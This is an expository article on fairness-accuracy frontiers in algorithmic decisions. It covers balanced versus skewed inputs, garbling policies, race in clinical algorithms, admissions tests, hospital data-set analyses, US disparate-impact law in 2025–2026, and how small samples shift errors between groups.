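According to the published abstract of Liang and colleagues, when inputs are not group-skewed, "banning group identity or other informative inputs is ...". This combines two results and is broader than the 2024 version of the paper in two ways. It includes inputs that are balanced but not strictly so, for which a ban on group identity may do no harm. It also makes balance the condition for the result on other inputs, whereas the 2024 version requires access to group identity. The example with doctor visits shows that balance isn't enough for that result, at least if "informative" means the same as "decision-relevant". UCLA Anderson Review goes further and describes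 the removal of any data as always harmful when inputs are balanced. The 2024 propositions are safer to rely on when applying the results.

### Full disclosure or added noise?

A designer who shouldn't ban an input still has to decide how to release it. Liang and colleagues answer this for designers who minimise a weighted sum of the two errors and the gap. Suppose the designer can use group identity and Red is the group that is easier to predict. If the agent prefers the fairness-optimal point to having no information, then

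- full disclosure of everything, including group identity, is best if the weight on Red's error is at least as high as the weight on the gap, and
- adding noise to the information about Red is best if the weight on the gap is at least as high.

This follows because Blue's error is the same everywhere on the flat frontier. The designer only has to decide whether a one-point increase in Red's error is worse than a one-point increase in the gap. If the designer weights the two equally, as a Rawlsian does, both policies are equally good.

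The noisy policy tells the hospital the best decision for every Blue patient. For Red patients, it gives the best decision with probability

β = (r_max − m_B) / (r_max − m_R)

and the opposite decision otherwise, where m_R and m_B are the two groups' lowest errors and r_max is Red's highest feasible error. (If Red's error can never reach m_B, the designer always sends the wrong decision.) In example B, β is (0.800 − 0.333)/(0.800 − 0.200), or seven ninths, and both errors come to 0.333. The more easily the hospital can predict Red's needs compared with Blue's, the more noise the policy adds. (The May 2024 text takes Blue's error from the Red-optimal point without group identity. The proof uses the point with group identity, as the formula does here.)

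Few hospitals would accept a system that deliberately gives them the wrong advice about two in nine Red patients. The policy also raises a legal question. US law distinguishes disparate treatment (deliberately treating people differently because of their group) from disparate impact (disproportionately harming one group, whatever the intent). The hospital's algorithm does not formally use group identity, because the hospital sees only a message. But the designer garbles the data differently for each group, so two patients who differ only in their group can face different chances of treatment. Liang and colleagues ask how the law should define disparate treatment when different people control the inputs and the algorithm, and leave the question open.

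Employers already face the tension between the two rules. US employment law forbids a selection procedure with a disparate impact unless it is job-related and a business necessity. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) explains that even a necessary procedure is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. If the permitted inputs are strictly balanced, there is always an alternative that is at least as accurate for both groups and no less equal, but it may have to use group identity, which the rule against disparate treatment restricts.

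### Plain disclosure can be worse than a ban

Both results on bans compare the best garbling that uses an input with the best one that doesn't. They don't compare a ban with handing the input over ungarbled, which may be a regulator's only alternative. Liang and colleagues state in a footnote that their results don't rank these two policies in general.

Example B shows why a designer might ban group identity. Suppose the groups are equally large and a utilitarian hospital sees all the other inputs. Without group identity, the hospital chooses error rates of 0.233 for Red patients and 0.333 for Blue patients. With it, the hospital can make better decisions for Red patients, so their error rate falls to 0.200 while Blue's stays the same. The gap grows from 10 to 13.3 percentage points. A designer who gives the gap more weight than Red's error would rather ban group identity than disclose it.

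Even under strict balance, an egalitarian may prefer to ban group identity. In the example with doctor visits, a hospital that doesn't know patients' group identity treats everybody, and the two groups' errors are (0.400, 0.400). If it learns each patient's group, the errors fall to (0.200, 0.150). An egalitarian would still prefer the ban because disclosure creates a gap of 0.050 between the groups, even though the ban at least doubles each group's error. If the egalitarian could garble the inputs freely, both errors could be 0.200.

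Free garbling is demanding for a regulator, who has to control what data the hospital receives, know each patient's inputs and group, and commit to the garbling in advance. In the constructions above, the regulator sends the hospital a decision for each patient, which is close to running the algorithm. Liang and colleagues leave to future work the question of what a designer can achieve with simpler garblings, such as those without randomness.

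Outright bans can also backfire when the agent cares about more than accuracy. Chan and Eyster studied universities that want a diverse intake but are barred from considering group identity. Such a university may select students on other characteristics related to group identity, which can reduce both the quality of its students and equity between the groups. Ellison and Pathak measured the losses from such a policy at Chicago's selective public schools by comparing the use of applicants' neighbourhoods as a stand-in for race with the use of race itself.

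### Race in clinical algorithms

Doctors disagree about whether algorithms should use a patient's race. Liang and colleagues observe that supporters of using race, such as the economist Charles Manski, often argue that it makes predictions more accurate overall. Opponents, such as Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, usually worry more about health inequalities between groups.

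If the people who care about inequality also control the algorithm, a ban doesn't serve their purpose. Judged by error rates, they can do at least as well with race as without it, and they do strictly better if the other inputs are strictly balanced. But this depends on their using race to make the errors more equal. If a hospital simply adds race to a model trained for accuracy, the gap may widen, as it does in example B. An opponent of race-based algorithms who expects hospitals to do this can consistently support a ban.

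Other objections to using race apply whether or not the inputs are balanced, and error rates don't capture them. Older equations for kidney function gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same blood test result, which could delay their treatment. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. Patients may object in principle to a formula that treats race as a biological fact, and a race-based rule may damage trust in doctors. The records may also understate one group's need because its members received less care in the past. Adding race could then make an algorithm reproduce that undertreatment more closely while its measured accuracy improved.

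### Admissions tests after the 2023 ruling

The University of California announced in 2021 that it would no longer use scores from the SAT and ACT, the two main US admissions tests. A task force of its academic senate had reported the year before that test scores helped predict students' success even when the university already knew their school grades. This was true in every demographic group the task force examined. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores are decision-relevant.

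If so, the second result on bans applies wherever a university may use group identity. Nobody who can garble the data freely should want to exclude test scores, however much they care about equality. A designer who cares most about accuracy should release everyone's scores, while one who cares most about the gap should release disadvantaged students' scores in full and add noise to those of advantaged students. Liang and colleagues liken this to the University of California's earlier practice of using test scores partly to find promising applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds who would otherwise have been ineligible.

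California law forbids the state's public universities from considering race. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court imposed a similar ban nationwide when it ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Without group identity as an input, the second result no longer applies, and a designer who cares enough about the gap may do best by banning test scores, like the egalitarian who bans the test that works better for Red. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest that the ruling may give some universities a reason to drop admissions tests. They point to a similar finding by Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, who model universities that face social pressure over whom they admit.

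The argument shows only that such a reason can exist. It applies only if a university puts a high weight on equal error rates and the scores widen the gap in those rates. A score that predicts success better for one group doesn't necessarily widen that gap, because the university uses it together with grades and the rest of the application. The model also leaves out unequal access to the tests and, in its basic form, the limited number of places.

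In early 2024, Dartmouth and Harvard announced that they would require test scores again. This is consistent with the theory, since a university that gives more weight to accuracy has no reason to give up a useful predictor. A university may also define fairness by whom it admits instead of by how accurately it judges applicants from each group. In that case, it can't decide whether to keep the test by comparing error rates.

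## Are real data sets balanced or skewed?

In the 2024 version of their paper, Liang and colleagues found skewed inputs in one of two hospital data sets and a borderline case of balance in the other. For both, they assumed that a hospital uses one algorithm for everybody and can't see group identity, and they counted every wrong prediction as a loss of 1.

### Choosing patients for extra care

The first data set comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues and contains 48,784 records of patients who described themselves as Black or White. A large academic hospital used an algorithm to score these patients' risk and automatically enrolled the top 3% in an intensive care programme. Liang and colleagues tried to predict which patients would have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year, because six was the 97th percentile. They had 149 inputs, covering demographics,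 past illnesses, costs, test results and medications.

To estimate the two group-optimal points, they divided the records at random into five equal parts. Using four of the parts, they trained one random forest (a model that combines the votes of many decision trees) on the Black patients and another on the White patients. They then applied both models to everyone in the fifth part and recorded each group's error. They repeated this with each part held out in turn and averaged the results.

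| Rule | Black patients' error | White patients' error |
|---|---|---|
| Best for Black patients | 0.042 | 0.019 |
| Best for White patients | 0.049 | 0.018 |
| Always predict "no" | 0.06 | 0.02 |

White patients have the lower error under both groups' best rules, so the inputs are skewed towards White patients. Using the Black patients' best rule adds only 0.001 to the White patients' error. For the inputs to be balanced, it would have to add more than 0.024, the difference between the groups' lowest errors.

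The last row of the table shows how much of this is due to the outcome being rare. A rule that predicts "no" for everybody looks accurate, although it would never enrol anyone, because it is wrong only about the patients who become very ill, about 6% of Black patients and 2% of White patients. The trained models improve on this rule by about 1.8 percentage points for Black patients and 0.2 points for White ones.

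Base rates make balance hard to achieve here, though they don't determine it in general. For the inputs to be balanced, the rule that works best for Black patients would have to be wrong about more than 4.2% of White patients, over twice the error of always predicting "no" for them. The lower error for White patients doesn't show that the inputs are more informative about them. A smaller share of White patients become very ill, so their error would be low even if the hospital had no inputs.

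The classification might change if a hospital considers a missed patient much worse than an unnecessary enrolment, because the best rule for each group would then predict "yes" far more often. The analysis also doesn't require the algorithm to match the real programme's 3% enrolment rate.

Liang and colleagues then tested whether the skew could be due to chance. They trained a model for Black patients on a random two thirds of the records and compared the two groups' errors on the remaining third. The null hypothesis was that, under this model, White patients' error is at least as high as Black patients'. They calculated a p-value by bootstrapping, or repeatedly resampling the test records, and repeated the procedure for five random splits.

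For a test at the 5% level, the median of the five p-values has to be below 2.5%. The threshold is stricter because some splits can produce low p-values by luck. If the null hypothesis is true, each split has at most a 2.5% chance of giving a p-value below 2.5%, so the chance that at least half of the splits do is at most 5%. The median was below 0.0001, both for random forests and for linear rules, which predict "yes" when a weighted sum of the inputs is high enough.

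### Readmission of diabetes patients

The second data set, from a 2014 study by Strack and colleagues, has 101,766 records of patients with diabetes. The groups are women and men. The task is to use 25 inputs, such as medications and days spent in hospital, to predict whether a patient will be readmitted.

| Rule | Women's error | Men's error |
|---|---|---|
| Best for women | 0.393 | 0.394 |
| Best for men | 0.393 | 0.393 |

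The errors are much higher than in the first data set because the outcome is harder to predict. About 46% of the patients were readmitted, so always predicting "no" would be wrong about 46% of the time. The random forests are wrong about 39% of the time.

In the rounded figures, women's error is 0.001 lower than men's in the first row and equal to it in the second. That would make the inputs skewed towards women, but the difference is too small to show whether they are. Liang and colleagues therefore tested a looser version of balance, in which the two groups' errors differ by less than one percentage point at each of the two optimal points. Their null hypothesis was that the errors differ by at least one percentage point at one or both optimal points.

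The median p-value for random forests was 0.0437, which is low enough to reject the null hypothesis at the 10% level but not at the 5% level. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Each test set has about 34,000 records, so the estimated difference between the groups has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and even a difference of exactly zero would give a p-value of about 0.03. Liang and colleagues report a p-value below 0.0001 for linear rules, which is therefore hard to explain and probably shouldn't count as much stronger evidence.

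Slightly skewed inputs would also pass this test. It supports only the claim that the gap between women and men is at most about a point under either group's best rule. So even if the inputs are slightly skewed, an extreme egalitarian who accepted worse predictions for both groups could narrow the gap by no more than about a point.

### The estimated frontiers

To draw the frontiers, Liang and colleagues considered only linear rules. They assigned a weight to each group's error, looked for the rule with the lowest weighted sum, and repeated this for many pairs of weights. Some of the weights were negative, because searching only for lower errors would miss the parts of the boundary where an error rises.

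Finding the exact best linear rule for each pair would have taken too much computing, so the researchers replaced the count of wrong predictions with the hinge loss, which grows with how far a prediction misses and is much easier to minimise. Support vector machines, a standard classification method, also use the hinge loss. The resulting rules aren't always the best linear ones, so the true feasible set may be somewhat larger than the estimated one.

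In the data on extra care, the Black-optimal and White-optimal points nearly coincide. A test put them within one percentage point of each other, though that is a generous margin when White patients' error is below two percent. The Pareto frontier is therefore very short, and there is little conflict between the groups over which rule is best. Along most of the fairness-accuracy frontier, both groups' errors rise as the gap between them shrinks. Liang and colleagues note that one would expect this shape if the same algorithm were best for both groups but predicted better for White patients. They had too few patients with identical inputs to test that explanation directly.

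In the diabetes data, both optimal points and the fairness-optimal point lie close together near the 45-degree line, so a designer faces almost no trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The data look much as they would if women and men were two random samples from the same population.

### What equal errors would mean for the hospital

In the first data set, no random forest in the study is wrong about fewer than 4.2% of Black patients, so equal error rates would require an error rate of at least about 4.2% for White patients too. Missing every very ill White patient would produce an error rate of only about 2%, so the hospital would also have to enrol healthy White patients.

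Few people who worry about racial inequality in health care want that. The example is a reason not to measure fairness by the share of wrong predictions when the outcome is rare. It doesn't count against the theorem, which applies to any loss function. A loss function that gave more weight to missed illness would probably be closer to what critics of the hospital's algorithm had in mind.

A regulator who controls only the inputs couldn't achieve equal errors in any case. A hospital that wants to minimise its average error will enrol nobody if it has no information, and it won't follow a rule with a higher average error than that. Enrolling nobody gives an average error between 2% and 6%, depending on the share of Black patients. The average is below 4.2% if fewer than about 55% of patients are Black, and at this hospital the share was far lower. Liang and colleagues reach the same conclusion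 from their estimated frontier for linear rules, where the fairness-optimal point is worse for such a hospital than having no information. In the diabetes data, by contrast, every point on the frontier is better for the hospital than having no information, so a regulator could achieve any of them by garbling the inputs.

They also estimated what would change if the hospital could use a separate linear rule for each group. A utilitarian would gain almost nothing in either data set, because a single rule already comes close to the lowest error for each group. In the random forest estimates for extra care, switching from the Black patients' best rule to separate rules would reduce White patients' error only from 0.019 to 0.018.

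A designer who cares only about the gap also gains nothing from separate rules, since a single rule can already close it. Designers who care about both the gap and the errors gain most, because narrowing the gap raises both groups' errors under a single rule but only White patients' error under separate rules. An egalitarian who uses average error to break ties would gain for the same reason, since separate rules equalize the errors at a lower level. Liang and colleagues point out that neither those who stress accuracy nor those who stress equality in the debate about race in medical algorithms have much to gain from separate rules in these data.

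### Two data sets are very few

These two classifications don't show whether balance or skew is more common. Both data sets cover hospital patients, and each classification is for one outcome, one pair of groups and one loss function. One classification is borderline, so neither is a clear example of strict balance. Liang and colleagues think it may be difficult to tell which is more typical without looking at data.

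Classifying more data sets would take little extra work where good data exist. A researcher can train a model on each group, test both models on both groups, and compare the four errors.

Data from lending and criminal justice lack some outcomes. A bank doesn't learn whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid, and a court doesn't learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. Liu and colleagues developed methods for such data, and in October 2026 they were still working on applications.

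### Do deployed algorithms reach the frontier?

Balance describes what the inputs allow, and the algorithm an organisation uses may fall well short of that. The best-known example is the hospital in the first data set, whose algorithm predicted patients' risk from past spending. Spending is a poor measure of need if some patients get less care than others who are equally ill. NIHCM, an American health care foundation, reports in its summary of the 2019 study that Black patients at the score for automatic enrolment had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Enrolling patients in a way that equalised the number of illnesses would have raised the share of Black patients in the programme from 18% to 47%.

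That is strong evidence of a disparity, but it doesn't show whether the hospital could have reduced it without making its predictions less accurate. *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (Auerbach, Liang and colleagues, 2024) develops a statistical test for this question. Its null hypothesis is that no permitted algorithm is both fairer than the current one and at least as accurate.

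The test uses the same kind of sample splitting as the test for skew. The researcher uses one part of the data to search, by any method, for an algorithm that looks better than the current one, and the other part to compare the two. The researcher repeats this for several splits and takes the median p-value. Because the comparison uses records that played no part in the search, a candidate that fit the first part well only by chance will tend to fail on the second. The researcher doesn't need to estimate the whole frontier, since one better algorithm is enough to show that the current one isn't on it.

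Auerbach and colleagues applied the test to the hospital's algorithm, rejected the null hypothesis, and concluded that the hospital could have reduced the disparity without losing any accuracy. This is compatible with the skew in the same data. Skewed inputs mean that designers may eventually have to choose between accuracy for both groups and a smaller gap, but the hospital hadn't yet reached that point.

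The finding may depend on what the algorithm is supposed to predict. The hospital's algorithm predicted spending, so it might already be close to the best available rule if accuracy meant predicting patients' costs instead of their health. An insurer interested only in costs might then defend the algorithm more easily than a hospital trying to find its sickest patients could. In any application of the test, failing to reject the null hypothesis is weaker evidence than rejecting it, because the search may have missed a better algorithm or the sample may have been too small to confirm one.

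Liu and Molinari also re-evaluated algorithms used in hospital care. Their method estimates the fairness-accuracy frontier and measures how far a given algorithm is from the fairest point on it. They found alternatives on the frontier that were fairer and more accurate.

An earlier paper, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2023), gave a more favourable picture. It separated two reasons why a fair model may be inaccurate. The first is a limit on accuracy set by the data, which would remain even if the designer knew the population perfectly. The second is the gap between that limit and a particular model's accuracy under a fairness constraint. On standard tabular data sets, the best existing methods for making models fairer came close to the limit, though missing values left more room for improvement.

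This doesn't contradict the findings about hospitals. Wang and colleagues evaluated methods designed to satisfy fairness constraints, whereas the hospital's algorithm predicted the wrong quantity and wasn't designed to satisfy one. Their limit is also a single accuracy figure for the whole population, so one can't tell from it whether the inputs are balanced. The later tests have the advantage that an auditor can apply them to a particular algorithm and say how confident to be in the conclusion.

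### Less discriminatory alternatives

Whether a fairer algorithm would be just as accurate also comes up in court. In US employment cases about disparate impact, once the employer has shown that its policy serves a legitimate business purpose, the workers have to show that a less discriminatory alternative exists (Knappenberger, 2026, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*). A test like the one by Auerbach and colleagues can provide evidence of such an alternative.

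The legal question differs from fairness-accuracy dominance in that an employer's legitimate interest may be accuracy over all applicants, not accuracy within each group. Suppose the hospital in example A uses the rule that is best for Red, with errors of 0.200 for Red and 0.633 for Blue. That rule is on the frontier because any other rule would be worse for Red. But if the groups are equally large, switching to errors of 0.333 and 0.367 would reduce the average error from 0.417 to 0.350 and almost close the gap between the groups. An employer in the same position would have a less discriminatory alternative even though its algorithm is on the frontier.

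If an employer already uses the rule with the lowest average error, another permitted rule can be fairer and equally accurate only if the two tie for the lowest error, whether the inputs are balanced or skewed. A fairer and equally accurate alternative therefore exists mainly where the current algorithm is less accurate than the best one, as at the hospital, and this has to be checked with data.

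The federal government largely stopped supporting such claims in 2025 and 2026. An executive order in April 2025 required agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement. In lending, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), deleted the "effects test", effective July 21, 2026. The test had been in the regulation since 1977. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the bureau's reading of the law contradicts 50 years of practice by Congress, courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept that reading.

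The Transportation Department followed in June 2026, announcing that it was rescinding its own disparate-impact regulation (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in June 2026 that the government's employment guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Knappenberger reports that the office would make disparate impact cases much harder to win. It would presume that selection procedures are related to the job, require workers to prove that the procedure itself caused the disparity, and accept an alternative only if it serves the employer's purpose equally well. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission,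 which issued the guidelines, has since asked the White House to review its proposal to withdraw them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The agencies can't repeal the statute, however. Congress wrote the rule about alternatives into the Civil Rights Act in 1991, and workers can bring cases themselves. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the commission, argues that the act's disparate-impact provisions cover AI hiring tools. She describes civil rights law as one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for such tools. The Supreme Court may narrow those provisions. It has agreed to review the role of disparate-impact evidence in a school admissions dispute, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the decision could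 affect employment cases too.

If courts require an alternative to be equally effective, statistical tests of improvability will matter more in the cases that remain. Workers could no longer rely on an algorithm that is much fairer but slightly less accurate. They would need a fairer algorithm that is at least as accurate, like the one Auerbach and colleagues found for the hospital.

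## What can be learned from small or incomplete samples?

The theorem assumes the designer knows how inputs, outcomes and groups are related in the whole population. A hospital has only a sample of past patients, often with far fewer from one group than from the other. A bank doesn't even have complete records for its sample, because it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

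### Estimating the frontier

Liu and Molinari estimate how far the feasible set extends in each direction rather than searching for the frontier directly. For a given pair of weights on Red's and Blue's errors, this extent is the lowest weighted sum of those errors that any algorithm can achieve.

The extents are easy to calculate because the best decision at one input value doesn't depend on the decisions at the others. In example A, with a weight of 1 on each group's error, treating patients with value 1 gives a sum of 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9, and not treating them gives 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1, so the lower sum is 0.9. For values 2 and 3, the lower sums are 0.8 and 0.4. The average of the three is 0.7, which is the sum of the errors at the corner (0.333, 0.367).

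With real data, a researcher first estimates each group's expected loss from each decision, given a patient's inputs. The researcher then takes the lower weighted sum for each patient in the sample and averages these sums. Liu and Molinari's 2024 draft used polynomial regressions for the first step. In the 2025 version, they switched to debiased machine learning, which allows flexible prediction models and corrects most of the error they introduce into the average. They re-evaluated algorithms for hospital care in that version.

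When the two decisions are almost equally good for a patient, a small mistake in the first step can lead to the wrong decision. Liu and Molinari assume that such patients are rare. Under this assumption and some technical conditions, they prove that the estimated extents are approximately normally distributed around the true ones in all directions at once, which makes it possible to test hypotheses about the frontier's shape.

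The test for balance uses the product of two gaps, Red's error minus Blue's at the Red-optimal point and the same difference at the Blue-optimal point. The product is negative exactly when the inputs are strictly balanced. It is −0.433 × 0.433 = −0.188 in example A, and −0.267 × −0.100 = 0.027 in example B. The null hypothesis is that the product is zero or positive, so a clearly negative estimate is evidence of strict balance. A positive estimate doesn't establish skew, because the sample may be too small to reject the null hypothesis. The same test can be used to check whether a ban on group identity hurts every designer, because it does so exactly when the other inputs are strictly balanced.

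To test whether an existing algorithm has a better alternative, Liu and Molinari consider all the pairs of errors that would improve on it, feasible or not. These pairs form a convex set, as the feasible pairs do. If the algorithm is on the frontier, a straight line separates the two sets, which touch only at the algorithm's own errors. If no line separates them, some feasible algorithm is better. The researcher can check every possible line by comparing how far the two sets extend in each direction, without first working out whether the inputs are balanced or skewed.

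### How a small sample shifts errors between groups

An estimated frontier can be close to the true one even when the algorithm fitted to the sample is at the wrong place along it. Fallah and colleagues study this problem for linear models with squared loss. Their planner weights Red's error by λ and Blue's by 1 − λ, and must use the same coefficients for everyone.

In the earlier example, there is a single input whose square averages 1 in both groups. The best coefficient is 2 for Red and 3 for Blue, and the noise variances are 1 and 1.5. A planner who weights the groups equally wants a coefficient of 2.5, which gives errors of 1.25 for Red and 1.75 for Blue. If the estimate from the sample is 2.6, the errors are 1.36 and 1.66. The average error rises by only 0.01, but Red's error rises by 0.11 and Blue's falls by 0.09, so the gap is 0.3 instead of the intended 0.5. With an estimate of 2.4,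 the average would also rise by 0.01, but the gap would be 0.7.

This happens because the weighted sum is lowest at 2.5 and so nearly flat there, while each group's own error is still sloping. A mistake of size m in the coefficient raises the weighted sum in proportion to m², but it shifts error between the groups in proportion to m. With a hundred times as much data, the planner's loss shrinks by a factor of about 100, but the shift between the groups shrinks by a factor of only about 10.

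Estimation can never lower both groups' errors below their planned levels, since the weighted sum can't fall below its minimum. Fallah and colleagues also prove that when samples are large, each group has a chance of nearly one half of doing better than planned. The proof assumes that the inputs are equally spread out in all directions and that the planner knows their spread. Under these conditions, almost every large sample makes one group better off than the planner intended and the other worse off. An auditor who checked only the overall loss would miss this.

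### How many people to sample from each group

Fallah and colleagues split the planner's expected loss from estimation into two parts. Variance comes from not knowing each group's coefficients. Leaving out some common factors, it is proportional to

λ²σ_R²ρ_R²/n_R + (1 − λ)²σ_B²ρ_B²/n_B,

where n_R and n_B are the numbers of records from each group, σ_R² and σ_B² are the noise variances, and ρ_R and ρ_B measure how widely the inputs vary. If the planner can afford a fixed number of records, this is lowest when

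n_R/n_B = λσ_Rρ_R / ((1 − λ)σ_Bρ_B).

The planner should therefore take more records from the group with the higher weight, the noisier outcomes or the more varied inputs. The rule resembles the one the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934 for surveys of a population divided into strata. If the weights and the spread of the inputs are equal but Blue's noise has a standard deviation 1.5 times as large as Red's, the best split of 1,000 records is 400 from Red and 600 from Blue.

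If the planner already knows how the inputs vary in each group, the loss comes entirely from variance. A lender may be in this position, because it sees the characteristics of all its applicants but learns about repayment only from borrowers. Fallah and colleagues prove that the best estimator for such a lender differs from ordinary least squares, the usual choice. They also find that the loss from estimation in this case is no larger when the two groups' coefficients are far apart than when they are close.

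The second part of the loss, which they call bias, appears when the planner has to estimate the spread of the inputs as well. The best compromise between the groups' coefficients depends on that spread, because a mistaken coefficient does more harm in a group whose inputs vary more. Suppose the planner in the example knows that the groups' coefficients are 2 and 3, but the square of Blue's input happens to average 1.5 in the sample instead of 1. With equal weights, the compromise is

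(1 × 2 + 1.5 × 3) / (1 + 1.5) = 2.6

instead of 2.5. If Blue's coefficient were 12, the same accident would give 8 instead of 7. The mistake would be ten times as large, and it would raise the average error by 1 instead of 0.01.

This part of the loss is proportional to

λ²(1 − λ)² · (1/n_R + 1/n_B) · ‖β_R − β_B‖²,

where the last factor is the squared distance between the groups' coefficients. For a given total, 1/n_R + 1/n_B is lowest when the two samples are the same size. A split of 900 to 100 makes it almost three times as large as a split of 500 to 500. When the groups are very different, bias outweighs variance, and the planner should sample them more evenly, even if one group's error has a much higher weight. A lender that can't learn about its applicants from other sources should then collect repayment data on similar numbers of Red and Blue borrowers.

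These rules are only approximate guides because they come from bounds that are accurate only up to constant factors, but they did well in simulations. In one simulation where the inputs' spread was known, Fallah and colleagues varied Red's share of a fixed number of records. The loss was lowest at a share of about 71%, close to the 73% that the theory had predicted. When the spread was unknown, the best share moved towards one half as the groups' coefficients grew further apart.

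Other simulations, with 15 inputs, show that estimation can harm one group more even when sample sizes are equal. With 30 records from each group and Blue's inputs 2.5 times as spread out as Red's, estimation raised Blue's error more than Red's. With 50 Red records, 30 Blue records and equal spread, it raised both errors by about the same amount. A shared model applies the same estimation mistakes to both groups, whichever group's data caused them, and those mistakes add more error in the group with more varied inputs.

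Fallah and colleagues also found the weight on the true frontier whose errors were closest to those of the fitted model. When the planner gave Red a very low or very high weight, the fitted model behaved as if the weight were less extreme. So a planner who strongly favours one group tends to get a more even compromise than intended. The data are simulated, so we can't infer from them how large the shift would be in a real hospital or bank. But the same mechanisms also apply to logistic regression, a common model for yes-or-no outcomes.

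### Too little Blue data can make balanced inputs look skewed

Fallah and colleagues prove that the error in estimating the whole frontier at once shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size. A large Red sample can't make up for a small Blue one, because the Blue-optimal end of the frontier depends on Blue records alone. That end is one of the two points that determine whether the inputs are balanced.

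Suppose there are ten inputs, all normally distributed, and that Blue's have twice the standard deviation of Red's. The noise variance is 1 for Red and 1.5 for Blue, and using Blue's coefficients adds 1 to Red's error. The true Blue-optimal point is then (2, 1.5). Red has the lower error at its own optimal point, so the inputs are strictly balanced. A researcher who estimates Blue's coefficients by least squares from n_B records adds, on average,

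1.5 × 10/(n_B − 11)

to Blue's error and a quarter as much to Red's, whose inputs vary less. The table shows the average errors of the estimated Blue-optimal rule, measured on new data.

| Blue records | Red's error | Blue's error | Inputs appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 2.375 | 3.000 | Skewed towards Red |
| 31 | 2.188 | 2.250 | Skewed towards Red |
| 41 | 2.125 | 2.000 | Balanced |
| 111 | 2.038 | 1.650 | Balanced |
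| Unlimited | 2.000 | 1.500 | Balanced |

With 21 Blue records, the researcher would conclude that even Blue's best rule serves Red better, and that a designer might have to make predictions worse for both groups to narrow the gap. The right response would be to collect more Blue records. (If the inputs varied equally in both groups, both errors would rise by the same amount and the classification wouldn't change on average.)

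Researchers can also create the illusion themselves by adding Red records to a small Blue sample. In the example with one input, the pooled coefficient is the average of 2 and 3 weighted by each group's share of the records. If nine in ten records are Red, the coefficient is 2.1 and the errors are (1.01, 2.31), whereas the true Blue-optimal point is (2, 1.5). The inputs look skewed whenever Blue records make up less than three quarters of the pool.

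Measuring errors on the same records that trained the model causes the opposite mistake. With 21 Blue records and ten inputs, the average squared error on those records would be about 0.79, compared with 3.0 on new data. Blue would then look much easier to predict than it is, and inputs that are truly skewed could look balanced. Testing on separate records prevents this but doesn't make up for having too few Blue records. One way to check for that problem is to refit Blue's rule on a quarter of the Blue records, then half, then all of them. If Blue's error is still falling quickly relative to Red's, it is too early to call the inputs skewed.

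### More rows or more inputs?

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018), the computer scientists Irene Chen, Fredrik Johansson and David Sontag argued that developers should often respond to unequal errors by collecting data instead of constraining the model. They split each group's expected error into three parts:

- noise, which remains even under the best possible prediction from the given inputs,
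- bias, which arises because the model's predictions are systematically off, and
- variance, which arises because the model depends on which people happened to be in the sample.

With squared loss, a model's error is the sum of noise, bias and variance, so the difference between two groups' errors is the sum of their differences in each. Records of more people reduce variance, a more suitable model reduces bias, and only better inputs reduce noise. Chen, Johansson and Sontag estimated the benefit of adding records by training models on larger and larger subsamples and extrapolating the error curve. In predictions of income, deaths in intensive care and book ratings, they found that collecting more data could often reduce disparities without reducing accuracy.

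"Bias" here has its older sense of an error that persists even with unlimited data. The bias that Fallah and colleagues study comes from mismeasuring the spread of the inputs and disappears as the samples grow.

This older split closely matches the test for group balance. If the designer may use any function of the inputs, the difference between the groups' lowest errors is a difference in noise. Red's extra error under Blue's best rule is bias, because that rule is systematically wrong for Red. Neither quantity depends on the number of rows, so more rows can show whether the inputs are balanced, but only different inputs or a different set of permitted models can change the answer.

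Wang and colleagues study the limit on fair models' accuracy. A new input can change that limit, but more rows from the same distribution can't, and neither can any of the 341 fair-learning algorithms counted in a survey they mention.

In small samples, though, a new input can increase error because the model has to estimate another coefficient. In the example with 21 Blue records and ten inputs, Blue's average error is twice the noise variance, or 3.0. With an eleventh input, it would be 20/9 times the remaining noise variance. The new input would therefore have to remove more than a tenth of the noise variance to lower Blue's error. With 511 Blue records, removing more than a five-hundredth would be enough.

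Excluding a decision-relevant input hurts every designer who can use group identity, but this result assumes a known population, in which a weak but informative input can do no harm. A hospital with few Blue records might make better predictions for Blue patients by leaving such an input out for now. That would be a reason to collect more Blue records, and with enough of them the hospital would no longer benefit from leaving the input out.

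### When some outcomes are never observed

Adding more rows doesn't help if the missing records differ systematically from the rest, as they may when a bank sees repayment only from borrowers. Liu and colleagues work out what can be learned from such data about the fairness-accuracy frontier, with and without an assumption about how people were selected.

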